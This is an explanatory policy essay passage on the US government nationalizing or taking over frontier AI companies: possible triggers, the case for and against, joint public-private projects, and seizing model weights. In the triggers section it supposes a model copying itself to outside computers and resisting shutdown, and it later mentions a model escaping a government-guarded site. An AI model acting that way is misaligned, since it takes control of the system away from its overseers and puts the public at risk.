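Returning an AI company would be harder than returning a railroad. A locomotive from 1917 was worn but usable when federal control ended 26 months later, in 1920. At OpenAI's 2025 pace of a major release about every 70 days, a company would release about eleven new models in that time. The government would have to keep training new models or hand back a company that had fallen far behind. If it trained them, Congress would have to decide who owned models that the company's staff had built with public money.

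### What might trigger a takeover

Writers on AI policy have suggested several events that might justify a takeover.

One possible trigger for a takeover is a capability threshold, such as a model's ability to design a biological weapon or do AI research without people. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the government would step in around 2027 or 2028, as companies approached superintelligence. Announcing a threshold in advance gives everyone time to prepare. But tests can miss an ability, and several companies may reach the threshold within months of one another, so a government that took over the first would soon have to decide whether to take over the others.

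Companies have proposed thresholds for action milder than a takeover. Anthropic, for example, proposed that regulators block any model that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) attacks this as permission to kill up to 50. That is unfair, since setting a threshold for banning a product does not mean approving every smaller harm, but any number will look callous to some people.

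The theft of a model's weights could also trigger a takeover. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, China steals the leading American model, and the White House responds by adding military and intelligence staff to the company's security team but leaves the company in private hands. Trying better security before a takeover seems right, because a takeover would not recover the stolen copy. It could only help prevent another theft, and better security might do that without a change of owner.

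A third trigger is loss of control, for example if a model copied itself to outside computers and resisted attempts to shut it down. Speed would matter most in such a case, and the developer's engineers would know the model best. Officials should have the power to order a shutdown and bring in help from other companies, but replacing the managers during the emergency could make things worse. The Center for American Progress mentions a recent bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, as an early attempt to address some of these risks.

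Finally, a developer might ask the government to take over. Altman has said it might be better if artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, "were a government project". He added that this didn't seem very likely at present, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. A company might ask because it could not protect its model from spies, or because it wanted to slow down and its rivals would not. A request removes most of the legal difficulty. But a company running out of money might also ask, and taxpayers could end up rescuing its investors. Kalash would rule out any automatic rescue.

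### The case for a takeover

Aschenbrenner mostly predicted a government project, but he also defended it. His case and similar ones depend on four premises:

1. The most advanced AI affects the security of the whole nation.
2. Private companies cannot manage the risks.
3. The government could manage them better.
4. One controlled project is safer than several competing ones.

If all four are true, the government should take over the leading developers. Ackerman, writing from the left, reaches the same conclusion and compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs.

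Few people in the debate deny the first premise, but it supports regulation at least as well as public ownership. In 1946 Congress made the government the only lawful owner of nuclear fuel. In 1954 it let private companies build and run reactors under license, and most American reactors have been privately operated since. Supporters of a takeover can reply that nobody licenses private companies to own nuclear weapons. The comparison depends on whether a frontier model is more like a reactor or a bomb. A general-purpose model somewhat resembles both, because it can write advertisements and computer viruses.

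Supporters of the second premise point to security and competition. A 2024 RAND study, *Securing AI Model Weights*, concluded that companies would need help from the national security community to stop the most capable foreign spies. A company that delays a risky model may also lose customers to one that doesn't. But the government can lend a company counterintelligence officers, and a rule that binds every developer removes that competitive disadvantage. Supporters' best reply is that Congress may take years to write such a rule, and that inspectors will know less than the people they inspect. The confused dispute over Fable's jailbreak supports that reply.

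The third premise is the weakest. Governments have lost dangerous secrets too. Klaus Fuchs passed the design of the atomic bomb to the Soviet Union from inside Los Alamos, and in 2017 hackers used a tool stolen from the National Security Agency in an attack that disrupted British hospitals. Federal pay is also far below what AI researchers earn.

Aschenbrenner could answer that a government, unlike a company, is free to delay a model until it is safe, but it would do so only if its leaders wanted to. In September 2026 Trump rejected calls from Altman and other AI executives to slow AI development, citing competition with China. A government laboratory under that policy might take more risks than a private one.

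The fourth premise is the most disputed. Aschenbrenner argues that a single project with a clear lead could use some of that lead to work on safety, while several companies in a close race can't. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group, disagreed in a 2024 essay on whether there should be only one Western project. They worry mainly about the power a single project would give whoever controlled it, who might face nobody with comparable technology. If there are several developers, each has rivals that can expose or resist an attempt to misuse AI. A single project also might not end the race, since China would still be competing.

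Supporters reply that Congress, the courts and inspectors can restrain a government project more effectively than they can a private company. They could, but the government has kept even its voluntary framework for new models secret, so this is a poor time to rely on their oversight.

The argument depends on a fifth premise, that nothing milder would work in time. Licensing, security help and shutdown orders each deal with part of the problem and leave the engineers in place. A takeover makes most sense as a last resort, and Congress would do better to set the conditions, payment terms and date of return in advance than to leave a president to improvise them.

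### A joint public-private project

Some proposals would combine government money and security with private staff. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. Leading AI, cloud and data center companies would do the work under multiyear contracts, and their supplies would get the highest priority rating under the Defense Production Act. Aschenbrenner expected something similar, a joint venture that companies would enter more or less voluntarily.

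The government would approve each major step and guard the sites, while the companies would still train the models. This gives each side the work it does well and avoids the cost of buying a company. The arrangement resembles the one at the contractor-run nuclear laboratories, except that the companies would probably insist on keeping the models they already own.

Congress created a milder hybrid in 1962 for communications satellites. Comsat was a private company with ordinary shareholders, but the president appointed three of its fifteen directors. They were too few to control the company, though they could report its activities to the government.

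Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang objected to a Manhattan Project for AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that China would notice such a large effort, treat it as an attempt at domination, and spy on it or sabotage it. A private race might alarm China too, but its leaders would find an openly declared national project harder to ignore. A joint project between the government and a company could also make it unclear who was responsible if, for instance, a model escaped from a government-guarded site while company engineers were testing it.

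### Weights without the staff

If federal agents lawfully copied the weights of the best available model, they would not get the engineers, the data centers, the training data or the code that produced the model. The developer would keep its own copy and carry on working.

Before the government can use the model file, it needs suitable chips, software that runs the model efficiently, and the instructions and filters that the developer normally adds. Good engineers could probably build a working service in weeks if the model had a familiar design, but an unfamiliar design would take longer. They could then fine-tune the model for government tasks.

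How long the model stays useful depends on the task.

| Use | Likely useful life | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting supply requests | Years | The work changes more than fine-tuning can handle |
| General office help | About a year | Staff have much better tools at home |
| An advantage over free models | Perhaps six months | Open-weight models catch up |
| Finding software flaws before an enemy does | A few months | The enemy gets a newer model |

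These figures are rough guesses, but their order is more reliable. The model stays useful longest for tasks with a fixed standard, and shortest for tasks where the government needs to be ahead of someone else. If the developer released a new model every 70 days, it would be about five releases ahead of the government's model by the end of the year.

The six-month figure is based on the assumption that open-weight models trail the best proprietary ones by that long. Once open-weight models caught up, the seized model would be no better than one the government could download for free. The government might still prefer the seized model if the open-weight one was Chinese.

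Security would worsen over time, because government engineers could patch the model against new attacks but couldn't train a successor. A model good at AI research might help them reconstruct the missing training process, but they would still need the computing power and data for a very large training run, and they would probably fail several times before succeeding.

Seizing the whole company might not solve the problem. Developers rent much of their computing from cloud companies, so the government would need a separate order to get it. The engineers could also resign, because the Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labor. Railroad workers had reasons to stay after the government took over in 1917, because it ran nearly every major railroad and soon raised their pay. But an AI researcher could quickly join a competitor, unless the government had taken over the competitors too.
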